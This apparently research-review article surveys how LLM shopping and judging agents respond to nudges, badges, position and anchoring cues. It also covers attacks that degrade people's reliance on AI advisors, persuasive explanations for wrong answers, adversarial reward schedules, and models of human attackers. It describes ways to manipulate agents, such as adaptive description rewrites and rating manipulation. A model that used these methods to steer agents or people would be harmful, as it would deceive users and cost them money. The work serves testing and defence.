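*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) contrasts nudges with prompt injection. An attacker who uses nudges needs neither access to the model nor hidden commands. A filter that looks for hostile instructions would not flag a ticked box or the words "best seller".

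A change in an agent's choices does not by itself show that a cue is harmful, because some cues are informative. An agent that prefers a kettle because it is a best-seller may be serving its user well. Researchers have also used findings on persuasion to test how reliably models refuse harmful requests.

### The basket game

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight models a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each prize. The player can see how many points each prize is worth, but not how many of each prize a basket holds. In most versions, the player loses 2 points for each of these numbers they uncover.

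A basket's value is the total points of the prizes in it. For example, if the five types of prize are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points, and a basket holds 4, 6, 5, 7 and 2 of them (invented quantities), the basket is worth 4 + 18 + 40 + 119 + 2 = 183 points. A sensible player would look at the 17-point prize first and stop when another look is unlikely to repay its cost. The game therefore records how a player searches for information as well as what the player chooses.

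In the default experiment, the game offered players the basket with the most prizes in total, which they could accept or decline. People chose this basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 33% to 99%. With the offer, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the basket in about 100% of games, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it in around 90% and did not differ significantly from people.

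Accepting this default was usually a good decision. People's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when the game offered it, and every model earned between 175 and 180. GPT-4o Mini, which had earned 143 points without the default, gained the most. The models were more susceptible to the default than people were, but this didn't lower their earnings in this experiment.

Suggestions harmed the models' performance more. In some games, the instructions recommended a randomly chosen basket at the start and revealed its largest number. People chose that basket 37% of the time, while the models chose it between 62% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 99% (Claude 3 Haiku) of the time. GPT-4o had matched people's earnings without a suggestion, at 171 points. When the suggestion came early, every model earned less than 160 points, while people earned 172.

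When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, people switched to it 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, sometimes giving up a better basket for a worse one. However, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time, so not every model is "hypersensitive" to every nudge.

The highlighting experiment deducted 1 point instead of 3 for uncovering the numbers for one prize. This is slightly more than a nudge, since it changes the deduction for getting information. Only three models looked at the highlighted prize first more often than people did. But when that prize was not the best one to look at, people turned to other prizes more often than any of the models did.

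Cherep and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to how most of them searched. Showing the models 12 games played by people made some, including GPT-4o, search more like people. Neither remedy removed the models' sensitivity to nudges.

The study also tested nudges designed to help. Callaway and colleagues had built a cognitive model of a player who weighs the value of more information against the cost of getting it. The model selects which numbers to reveal at the start to raise the player's expected earnings. With six numbers revealed at random, people earned 163 points on average. When the model selected three of the six, people earned 174, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 176 and o3-Mini 180.

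Four of the eight models earned more as the revealed numbers became more useful, as people did. A theory of human choice therefore helped improve some models' decisions without further human data. Well-chosen information would help almost any competent player, so this result doesn't show that the models think as people do.

### Agents in a web shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated online shop. Each of 17 models had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the cart. Before the agent read a page, software could add a sentence below one product's name, for instance that it was a best seller or that experts recommended it. Thirty people also made 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

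The table shows how much an added sentence raised the probability of choosing a product, averaged over ten sentences.

| Chooser | Products as listed (percentage points) | Same rating and price (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
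| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The paper claims that agents are more susceptible to bias than people on every dimension measured. For the added sentences, only 8 of the 17 models were more susceptible than people in the condition where both were tested. The largest effects occur when the products have the same rating and price, and people might also rely on an added sentence when little else separates two products. The average also includes sentences that change the deal itself by offering free shipping or two items for the price of one.

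A model can choose badly even when the added sentences have little effect on it. They barely affected GPT-4.1 Nano because it nearly always bought the product it had viewed first. Ratings had a large influence on most models. A higher rating made o4 Mini 81 percentage points more likely to choose a product, while the increase for people was 5 points and not statistically significant. Following ratings is often sensible, but when a model relies on them so heavily, they are an obvious thing for a dishonest seller to manipulate.

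The user's instructions could change this behaviour. In tests with six models, the added sentences had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When the prompt said that the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agents followed the added sentence almost every time.

Instructions were less effective against position bias. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) presented Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and badges. All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of selection about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't substantially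 reduce the effect.

To separate the influences, they fitted a standard choice model in which the probability of choosing product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where U_j adds up the contributions of the product's position, badges, price and other features, and the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to U. This multiplies the product's odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, which become 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%. The same badge raised a 10% chance to 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag reduced it to between 8% and 9%.

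### What a cue is worth in money

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured influence on a model's choices in money, because a change in how often an agent chooses a product does not show how much a user might lose. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is the sentence's price-equivalent.

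When GPT-4o chose between headphones, a claim that one pair was the best-seller, chosen by more than 10,000 customers, offset a price difference of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts offset 19.8%. Framing offset 22.3% when one product carried the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences state the same fact, so the effect comes from the presentation, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

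The choice share alone could overstate a cue's influence. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but the sentence had about the same effect as a 1.6% price cut, so it mattered little unless the products were otherwise nearly tied.

The effects varied between models. The keep-or-return framing had no effect on Llama-3.3-70B, and Claude Sonnet chose the nearly sold-out product only 19% of the time at equal prices. Nova Micro kept choosing some products at more than double the price, but even without any cue it often chose the more expensive of two identical products. Because it was largely insensitive to price, its very large price-equivalents don't measure how persuasive the sentences were.

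Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six product pairs in each of two categories, and most of the models they tested were older. They did not give the task to people, so their conclusion that agents differ from people relies on earlier research into human persuasion.

### Newer models and more reasoning

Halimeh and colleagues tested newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. They adapted an online grocery experiment that other researchers had run with people. Each of 3,600 agents bought one of two products in six categories, such as milk and pasta. The page preselected one product, described it as having the highest customer satisfaction, or did neither.

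They also compared agents with reasoning switched off to agents with reasoning set to high. They based their predictions on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. More reasoning should weaken the effect of a default, which works on people largely without reflection, but might strengthen the effect of a claim about other customers, which works only if the chooser processes it.

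| Presentation | Chose the nudged product, no reasoning | Chose the nudged product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions held on average, and both nudges affected all six models, but the effect of high reasoning differed widely between models. It reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, about chance level. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's choice of the product with the satisfaction claim from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that product every time at both reasoning settings, so its rate could not increase.

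The agents responded more strongly than the people in the original experiment, but they did not necessarily make worse decisions. The user had stated no preference, and a preselected product could be as good as the others. There is also a simpler explanation for the effect of reasoning. A ticked box is weak evidence of a product's quality, whereas high customer satisfaction is a reason to buy it. An agent that weighed the evidence more carefully would give the box less weight and the satisfaction claim more, even if it had nothing like the two kinds of human thinking.

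Newer models still show these effects, but their size depends on the task and the setting. GPT-5 responded less than GPT-4o when products differed in rating and price, but almost as strongly when they didn't.

### Models that recommend and judge

Errors are easier to identify in tasks that have a correct answer. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models on academic paper review and added cues such as a famous institution's name. This authority cue lowered accuracy by as much as 32.5% (for Gemini-3-pro).

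Developers also use language models as judges to score other models' answers, so anyone who wants a high score has a reason to influence the judge. One possible influence is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later estimate towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this with earlier scores assigned at random, which contain no information about the answer and so give a judge no good reason to move towards them. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise a judge's independence.

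*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting influence human judges as well as models. It also cites a benchmark of six cognitive biases in which about 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour a conclusion suggested in advance, even in model judges that could use tools to gather their own evidence.

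### Whether labels for human biases fit models

People and language models can accept a default option for different reasons. People may keep it to avoid the effort of comparing alternatives or because they prefer to leave things as they are. A language model doesn't get tired, but it may reproduce a human pattern from its training text, react to particular wording, or make an error that people don't make.

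*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), later training on instructions, and random variation in training, and found that the models' cognitive biases came mainly from pretraining. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but pretraining could also create biases that the writers never had.

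Famous experiments are a poor test of how language models make decisions because the training data may include descriptions of them. A model that gives the usual answers to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem might be reproducing a textbook account. A new scenario with the same structure would be better evidence, although a model could also have learned the general pattern from text.

Exact wording also matters. When Buecheler and colleagues tried twelve truthful rewrites of one product description, the price-equivalent for GPT-4o ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. The type of expert mattered too, not just the word "experts". On a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth 1.9%, whereas one from suitable experts was worth 21.6%.

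Other errors have no clear human counterpart. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding that model judges mark down answers that express uncertainty, while human judges do not. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) describes studies in which models' irrational answers differed from those of adults and children. A tester who checked only for human biases could miss these errors.

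Larger experiments can't by themselves settle what causes a bias. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) measured eight cognitive biases in 45 models using more than 2.8 million responses. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) objects that existing benchmarks often find surface-level correlations without showing how a bias arises. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) accepts that the mechanisms differ from those in people and defends the tests as useful measurements of behaviour. This position is reasonable if the name of a bias is treated as a prediction to check rather than an explanation.

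The label is most useful when it helps researchers predict something that a plain robustness test would miss. Such a test might reword a task or shuffle the options and count how often the answer changes. It could show that an agent is unstable, but it would give no reason to expect that a pre-ticked box would influence the agent, or that reasoning would weaken one cue and strengthen another. Dual-process theory led Halimeh and colleagues to make both predictions before they ran the experiment.

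A technique's label can also be misleading about its effect on a model. Scarcity is a standard technique for persuading people, but it was worth no more than 2% of the price for any of the six models that Buecheler and colleagues compared. Allouah and colleagues found that a low-stock tag had no significant effect on two models and made the third less likely to buy. In the web-shop experiment by Cherep and colleagues, however, scarcity sentences had positive effects when ratings and prices were equal, so the effect depends on both the wording and the alternatives.

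A further experiment could test whether an agent uses the shop's customer satisfaction claims as evidence or is biased towards products that carry them. Researchers could tell the agent that the shop had assigned the claims to products at random. An agent that had been using the claim as evidence should then ignore it. If it still chose the product with the claim, the case for a bias would be stronger.

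### Behavioural testing before deployment

Cherep and colleagues argue that developers should run behavioural tests before letting models act for users. Ordinary agent benchmarks mostly check whether an agent completes a purchase, so an agent can pass while regularly buying the wrong product.

Some useful tests of agents need no comparison with people. Allouah and colleagues showed agents several products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. This is a clear error however people would choose, and it costs the user money.

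Tests also need to cover the exact version and settings that users will get. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row. Halimeh and colleagues recommend reporting susceptibility for each reasoning setting, monitoring an agent's choices for changes, and checking important actions against the user's criteria before the agent carries them out.

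Testing an agent with a fixed list of nudges can understate its vulnerability, just as a fixed set of attacks can for an image classifier, because a seller can look for something that works better. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales shares of competing products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of the combinations of product and buying agent, one rewrite made no significant difference. In the rest it produced large gains, including 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer. Testers therefore need adaptive attacks here too, and can start their search from the list of human biases.

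## Experiments in which the person deciding is the target

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision, and that person may decide correctly even when an attack fools the model. Suppose an attacker alters an X-ray so that a doctor's AI assistant misses a fracture. The doctor may see the fracture and reject the advice, or follow the advice and send the patient home. A doctor who catches the error may also start to ignore the assistant on later X-rays, including those it reads correctly. An attacker might want to cause a wrong decision or to make the doctor lose confidence in the assistant, and a model's robust accuracy doesn't measure how often an attack does either.

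Researchers who study such effects distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude that people report, usually in a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour that an experimenter observes, such as whether people's final answers match the AI's advice. Attitudes and behaviour can differ. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a review of misleading information and its effects, cites a study in which people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false.

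### Errors on easy and difficult bird pictures

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on attacks and reliance. Participants sorted pictures of birds into nine categories with help from an AI that was 96% accurate on test pictures. For each picture, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one.

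All participants began with 16 pictures, and an attack made the AI name the wrong bird on five of them. The researchers varied the choice of pictures to attack and the AI's wrong answer independently, which gave four groups. The attacked pictures were either random or ones on which people were likely to be confident. To predict confidence, the researchers had asked 179 other people to identify birds without help, and treated wide agreement on a picture as a sign of confidence. The AI's wrong answer was either a random bird or the bird that a neural network rated least similar to the picture.

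Participants then saw ten more pictures without any attacks. The AI was right about all ten, so participants who no longer relied on it were rejecting correct advice.

Among the 225 participants with valid data, errors on pictures that people find easy reduced later reliance more than errors on random pictures (p = 0.031). The effect was small, with the choice of pictures accounting for about 2% of the variation in reliance (η² = 0.021). Reported trust changed in the same direction, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A likely explanation is that people can recognise a wrong answer only if they know the right one, so they could mistake an error on a difficult picture for good advice.

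The result also depends on how reliance is measured. Lu and colleagues found a significant difference in how often participants' final answers matched the AI's, but not in how often participants switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. For example, a participant whose first answer matches the AI's on six of the ten pictures, and who switches to the AI's answer on one of the other four, has a final match rate of 70% but a switching rate of only 25%. The switching rate measures the AI's influence more directly, but it uses fewer decisions per person, so a small effect is harder to detect.

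Every group saw five errors, and no group used the AI without an attack. The experiment therefore compares ways of placing errors but does not show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall. A faulty model that made the same five errors might have had the same effect.

It made no significant difference whether the AI's wrong answer was a random bird or the least similar one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network's measure of similarity doesn't match people's judgments, so the bird it ranked least similar may not have looked especially absurd to participants. They also designed an algorithm for choosing when to attack, but tested it only on simulated people.

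### When more attacks do less damage

In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that tests of robustness should include a person's changing trust in the AI, which few papers on adversarial examples consider. They simulated a person making ten decisions with an AI's help. An attacker could change the AI's answer on any number of them, and they measured how often the final decisions were wrong.

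The most damaging strategy used only two attacks. The damage that attackers could achieve levelled off or fell when they attacked more often.

This result comes from the rule for updating trust, which runs from 0 to 1:

new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × latest score

The score is the person's assessment of the AI's latest performance. Trust starts at 0.8, and the person follows the AI whenever trust is at least 0.7. If an attack causes an obvious error and the person scores the AI at 0.1, trust falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the person decides the next case alone. If the AI does well on that case and scores 0.9, trust rises to 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.708, and the person follows the AI again. An attack made while trust is below 0.7 doesn't affect the decision and prolongs the period in which the person ignores the AI.

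The simulation therefore assumes that people notice the AI's errors, stop following it when their trust falls to a fixed level, and follow it again after it does well. It also assumes that an attack never affects the person's own judgement. In the main simulation, the person is right 90% of the time and the AI only 80%, so when there is no attack, a person who stops trusting the AI makes half as many errors as one who follows it.

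If the AI were more accurate than the person, losing trust in it would be harmful in itself. This was the case in the last part of the bird experiment, where all the AI's advice was correct. Fan and colleagues varied the accuracy of both the AI and the person, and found that the simulated team was more vulnerable when the person was less accurate or quicker to trust the AI. But they used the same rule for updating trust throughout, so these tests can't show whether people update their trust this way.

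The paper also describes the scores inconsistently. One passage says the score depends on whether the person trusts the AI and is high whenever the person does. If that were literally the rule, trust would never fall below 0.7 and each extra attack would do more damage. For a closer look at two attacks, Fan and colleagues instead set the score at 0.3 after an attack and 0.7 otherwise. Under that rule, trust that had fallen below 0.7 could approach 0.7 again but never reach it. The simulation presumably used some other combination of these rules, but readers can't reconstruct the result from the description.

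Only experiments with people can establish how many errors they tolerate, whether their trust returns and how quickly. Such an experiment would need to expose different groups to different numbers of attacks, including none, and record final decisions as well as reported trust.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

The same three researchers later tested a different kind of attack in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026). They assumed that the AI's answer was already wrong and that the attacker controlled the explanation shown with it. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Ten answers were correct and had valid explanations, while 30 were wrong and had explanations written to make them seem convincing. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their rating on.

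In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Knowledge of the subject therefore gave some protection, but participants used it for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

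The near-equal scores of 4.53 and 4.59 make people seem worse at spotting errors than they were. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, which removes that rating from the comparison. Weighting the two groups of ratings by size gives averages of about 4.5 for wrong answers and 4.9 for correct ones. The gap is still small on a seven-point scale, but much larger than 0.06.

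People trusted wrong answers more on medium and hard questions than on easy ones. They also tended to trust explanations that resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, more than flattering or emotional ones. But the experiment mainly measured reported trust, so it does not show how often people would have acted on a wrong answer.

Participants' trust ratings in the experiment fell gradually when they repeatedly detected misleading explanations and recovered after a run of correct answers, as the simulation assumed. However, Fan and colleagues found that trust depended mainly on the current explanation and carried over little from one question to the next. The simulation gave past trust a weight of 80%, which may be far too much for a task like this. If each new explanation largely resets people's trust, an attacker would lose less by attacking often.

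### An adversary trained on people's choices

An attacker can also influence people by controlling what they experience, such as the rewards an app gives them. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a general method for finding such attacks. Like many black-box attacks on classifiers, it relies on a substitute model.

The researchers fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of past events, to the choices people had made in an ordinary version of a task. An adversary then practised against this substitute, because practising against real people would have taken far too long. It learned by trial and error how to elicit the behaviour it was rewarded for, and the researchers tested it on new participants. The substitute had learned from human behaviour, unlike those in the experiments with altered photographs, which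 were image classifiers.

In one task, participants made 100 choices between two squares and earned a cent for each reward they found. An adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but participants saw a reward only if they chose that square on the trial when it held one. The adversary could therefore assign the other square's rewards to trials on which participants were unlikely to choose it.

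The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The substitute had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so about three-quarters of the effect transferred to people. Human data seem to have been important, since an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the human-based substitute to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

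This task resembles an app or website that controls when users get discounts or other rewards. But the squares had no meaning, the stakes were tiny, and participants had no information except the rewards they found. People who choose between real products can read reviews, ask friends or go elsewhere.

Another task tested self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common shape, which made up 90% of them, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order. Participants made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. The adversary did not see their responses, so it could not adapt to individuals. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

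Jobs such as baggage screening also involve watching for a rare signal, but a screener has to recognise objects that may be hidden or ambiguous, while the shapes in the experiment were easy to tell apart. An attacker would also seldom control the order of everything a screener sees. The two extra errors in 350 responses show that order matters, but they are weak evidence of how often a trained screener would miss a weapon.

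The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with a partner. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to return. If the participant invested 10 units, for example, the partner received 30. Returning 10 would leave each with 20.

Two versions of the adversary played the partner. One was designed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot in the early rounds to encourage investment, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a partner that repaid random amounts. The other was designed for a fairer outcome, in which both players earned the same total, and the gap between their earnings was significantly smaller than with the random partner.

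This is the closest of the three tasks to a familiar kind of deception, in which a seller builds a good reputation and then cheats. But participants lacked most of the protections people use against cheats. They could not choose another partner, check the partner's record with others or enforce a contract. They also played for only a cent per unit, and people may be more careful with larger sums.

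### A hand-designed rival and a way to detect manipulation

The task with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare quantitative models of choice with general psychological principles. The winning program used a psychological principle. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, started from the idea that people are attracted to regularity, and their program gave the target's rewards a recognisable rhythm that stopped if the participant chose the other option.

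The 262 people who played against this program chose the target 69.8% of the time, a large effect (d = 1.16). Two slightly different versions achieved 70.4% and 69.2%. The competition confirms that the timing of rewards can strongly influence choices in this task even when both options have the same number of rewards, though it isn't a direct replication because it did not repeat Dezfouli and colleagues' method. A simple idea from psychology also did about as well as an adversary trained with neural networks, although nobody tested the two on the same participants.

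Participants earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could expect from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, so the bias cost people about three cents.

The experiment does not prove that regularity caused the preference. The program also hid many of the other option's rewards, so participants may have avoided it because it seemed less rewarding. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for patterns from other explanations, such as a wish for control or a dislike of risk.

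Effects outside the laboratory may be much smaller. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that estimated the average effect of nudges at only d = 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. Their own program controlled all the feedback participants received, which few real nudges do.

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, studied how such reward schedules work and who is vulnerable to them. They fitted very small recurrent networks to behaviour in the two-option task and the rare-signal task. In the two-option task, they examined the preference that a network settled on when an option went unrewarded. Under an adversary, this preference moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, or from 44% to 75% in choice probability. They interpret this as a change in the whole process of choosing rather than a series of influences on single choices.

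They also report that behaviour before the manipulation predicted susceptibility (r = −0.60), and that 36% of people were resistant. The correlation may exaggerate how well anyone could identify vulnerable people in advance. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting preference, people who start further from the target have more room to move towards it, which by itself produces a negative correlation.

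### Protecting the person who decides

Lu and colleagues suggest that defenders make the AI especially robust in cases where people are confident, or use decoy cases of this kind to detect attackers. This would help preserve trust in a good system, but people are also most likely to catch the AI's errors in these cases. Errors in difficult cases may damage trust less and still lead to more wrong decisions, so a defender who protected only the easy cases would not prevent the more dangerous errors.

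The AI's explanations are a poor safeguard if an attacker can influence them. In their 2025 paper, Fan and colleagues suggested that users could ask for explanations to check the AI's answers, but their later experiment shows how convincing an explanation for a wrong answer can be. A safer check would use information the attacker doesn't control, such as the original documents or a colleague's opinion. Asking people to record their own answer before they see the AI's, as in the bird experiment, might also help them use what they know, but none of these experiments tested that as a defence.

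Allred and colleagues report that warnings reduce people's tendency to believe a statement because they have heard it before, and that careful thought helps them recognise false headlines. However, false information can still influence people after a correction. Too many warnings could also make people suspicious of a system that is usually right, which is what some attackers want. Developers therefore need to measure whether a warning makes people reject good advice as well as bad.

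The reward experiments show why checking totals is not enough to detect manipulation. An inspector who counted the rewards in the task with two squares would find 25 for each and conclude that the system was fair. The inspector would have to compare the timing of the rewards with each person's choices to find the manipulation.

George and colleagues propose an audit that fits a small network to each user's recorded behaviour and flags unusual changes in preference. Such a change does not prove manipulation, because the user may have found a better product. The audit also creates a risk, because Dezfouli and colleagues used this kind of model of human choice to train their adversary. Fan and colleagues (2025) instead recommend making users' behaviour harder to record and predict. Auditors could avoid modelling real users by running the system on test accounts, but a system that adapts to individuals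 might treat those accounts differently.

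## Models and experiments on human attackers

People who attack systems have limited time, memory and information, as do the people they target. Defenders who could predict an attacker's choices might stop more attacks with the same resources. To make such predictions, they first have to decide what kind of attacker to assume.

### Worst-case, rational and observed attackers

Robustness researchers assume the most harmful attack that the threat model allows, whether or not anyone would carry it out. Game theorists assume an attacker who knows the rules and payoffs and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. These two attackers can behave differently, because the attack that harms the defender most may not be the one with the highest payoff for the attacker. In experiments, researchers observe the choices of human attackers, who may not behave like either of these.

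The choice of attacker affects the choice of defence. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, compare two decision rules, using the example of a doctor who must choose a treatment although some of the patient's measurements may vary. Applied to a defence d and an attack a, the worst-case rule is

d* = arg max_d min_a U(d, a)

where U is the value of the result to the defender. The rule finds the worst result for each defence and picks the defence whose worst result is best. The Bayesian rule weights each attack by its probability:

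d* = arg max_d Σ p(a) U(d, a)

Harikumar and colleagues prove that the guaranteed result never improves as the assumed perturbations grow. A defender who prepares for very strong attacks may therefore give up a lot of ordinary performance.

### Adversarial risk analysis

The Bayesian rule uses probabilities for the attacker's actions, and these may change when the defence changes. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender estimates them by modelling the attacker's own decision. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals, the attacker's beliefs about the defences and the resources each attack would take, then works out what the attacker would do in each case. This gives p(a | d), the probability of attack a under defence d, which replaces p(a) in the Bayesian rule.

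Suppose a company can protect its phishing detector against either simple image tricks, such as blurring a logo, or gradient-based attacks, but can't afford both. A successful image trick costs the company 40, and a successful gradient-based attack costs it 100. The worst-case rule favours protecting against gradient-based attacks, because the company can then lose at most 40.

Now suppose that either attack earns the attacker 50 if it succeeds. Simple tricks take effort worth only 5, so the attacker will certainly use them if they work, and the company will lose 40. If the company blocks them, the attacker has to use gradients. The company doesn't know how much effort that would take and considers every value from 20 to 120 equally likely. The attack is worthwhile only if the effort is below 50, which has a probability of 30%, so the company's expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. On this analysis,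 the company should block the simple tricks.

The attacker's beliefs also affect the company's expected loss. If the attacker thinks a gradient-based attack has a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 25, so the attack is worthwhile only if it costs less than 25. This lowers the probability of an attack to 5%, and the company's expected loss is then 5 even if the attack would always succeed.

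These results depend heavily on the company's estimates. If it had considered costs from 20 to 70 equally likely, the probability of a gradient-based attack would have been 60% and the expected loss 60, so leaving that route open would have been the wrong choice. The analysis can also continue indefinitely, because the attacker may be trying to predict a defender who is predicting the attacker, so the analyst has to end it at some level.

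Adversarial risk analysis doesn't require a rational attacker. A defender can take p(a | d) from a model of how people actually choose, if a reliable one exists.

### Instance-based learning

One candidate model of human attackers is instance-based learning, a theory that Gonzalez and two colleagues proposed in 2003. It assumes that people judge an option by remembering what happened when they chose it in similar situations. Recent and frequent outcomes come to mind more easily, so they influence the judgement more.

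The model gives each remembered outcome an activation, which measures how easily it comes to mind:

A = ln Σ t^(−d)

Here t is the number of steps since the outcome occurred, d is the rate at which memories decay, and the sum includes every time that outcome occurred. The model then converts activations into weights:

P_i = exp(A_i / τ) / Σ exp(A_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most active memory. The option's expected value is the weighted average of the remembered outcomes.

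Suppose someone gained 10 from an attack one step ago and 0 from the same attack four steps ago. With a decay of 0.5, the memory of the 10 has an activation of ln(1) = 0 and the memory of the 0 has an activation of ln(0.5) = −0.69. With a temperature of 0.354, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the person expects about 8.8 from another attack, compared with a plain average of 5.

If the zero occurred more than once, its frequency counteracts the effect of recency. With another zero nine steps ago, the expected value falls to about 6.3. The expected value also depends on the temperature, and at 1.0 the original two memories give 6.7.

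The full model adds random noise to the activations, so the same history can lead to different choices. It also gives less weight to memories of situations that differ from the current one.

### The Insider Attack Game

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) tested this model on people who played employees stealing data from their company. In each trial, the player chose one of six computers, two of which had a security analyst watching. The screen showed the reward for a successful attack on each computer, the penalty for being caught and how often an analyst watched it. After choosing, the player might see a warning that an analyst was watching, and could then attack, or withdraw and score zero.

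An algorithm from game theory decided when to give false warnings. The probability of a warning on an unwatched computer was

(penalty × m / reward) / (1 − m)

where m is the probability that an analyst is watching. One computer had a reward of 5, a penalty of 5 and an m of 0.36, so it gave a false warning on 0.36/0.64, or about 56%, of the occasions when no analyst was watching. In 100 attempts, the player would see 36 true warnings and 36 false ones. Attacking after every warning would win 5 points 36 times and lose 5 points 36 times, for an average of zero.

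The algorithm assumes that a rational attacker will withdraw when the expected payoff is zero for both attacking and withdrawing. Since warnings appeared in two-thirds of trials on average, it predicted attacks in the remaining third. Cranford and colleagues tested the algorithm with online participants, who each played 100 trials and earned two cents a point up to a limit.

| Condition | Participants | Rational prediction | Trials in which people attacked |
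|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98.4% |
| True and false warnings | 98 | 33% | 79.4% |
| Same, with the rate of false warnings shown | 96 | 33% | 81.1% |

The warnings prevented some attacks, but far fewer than the theory predicted. People attacked after about 72% of warnings, equally often whether the warning was true or false. Telling them how often the warnings were false made no significant difference.

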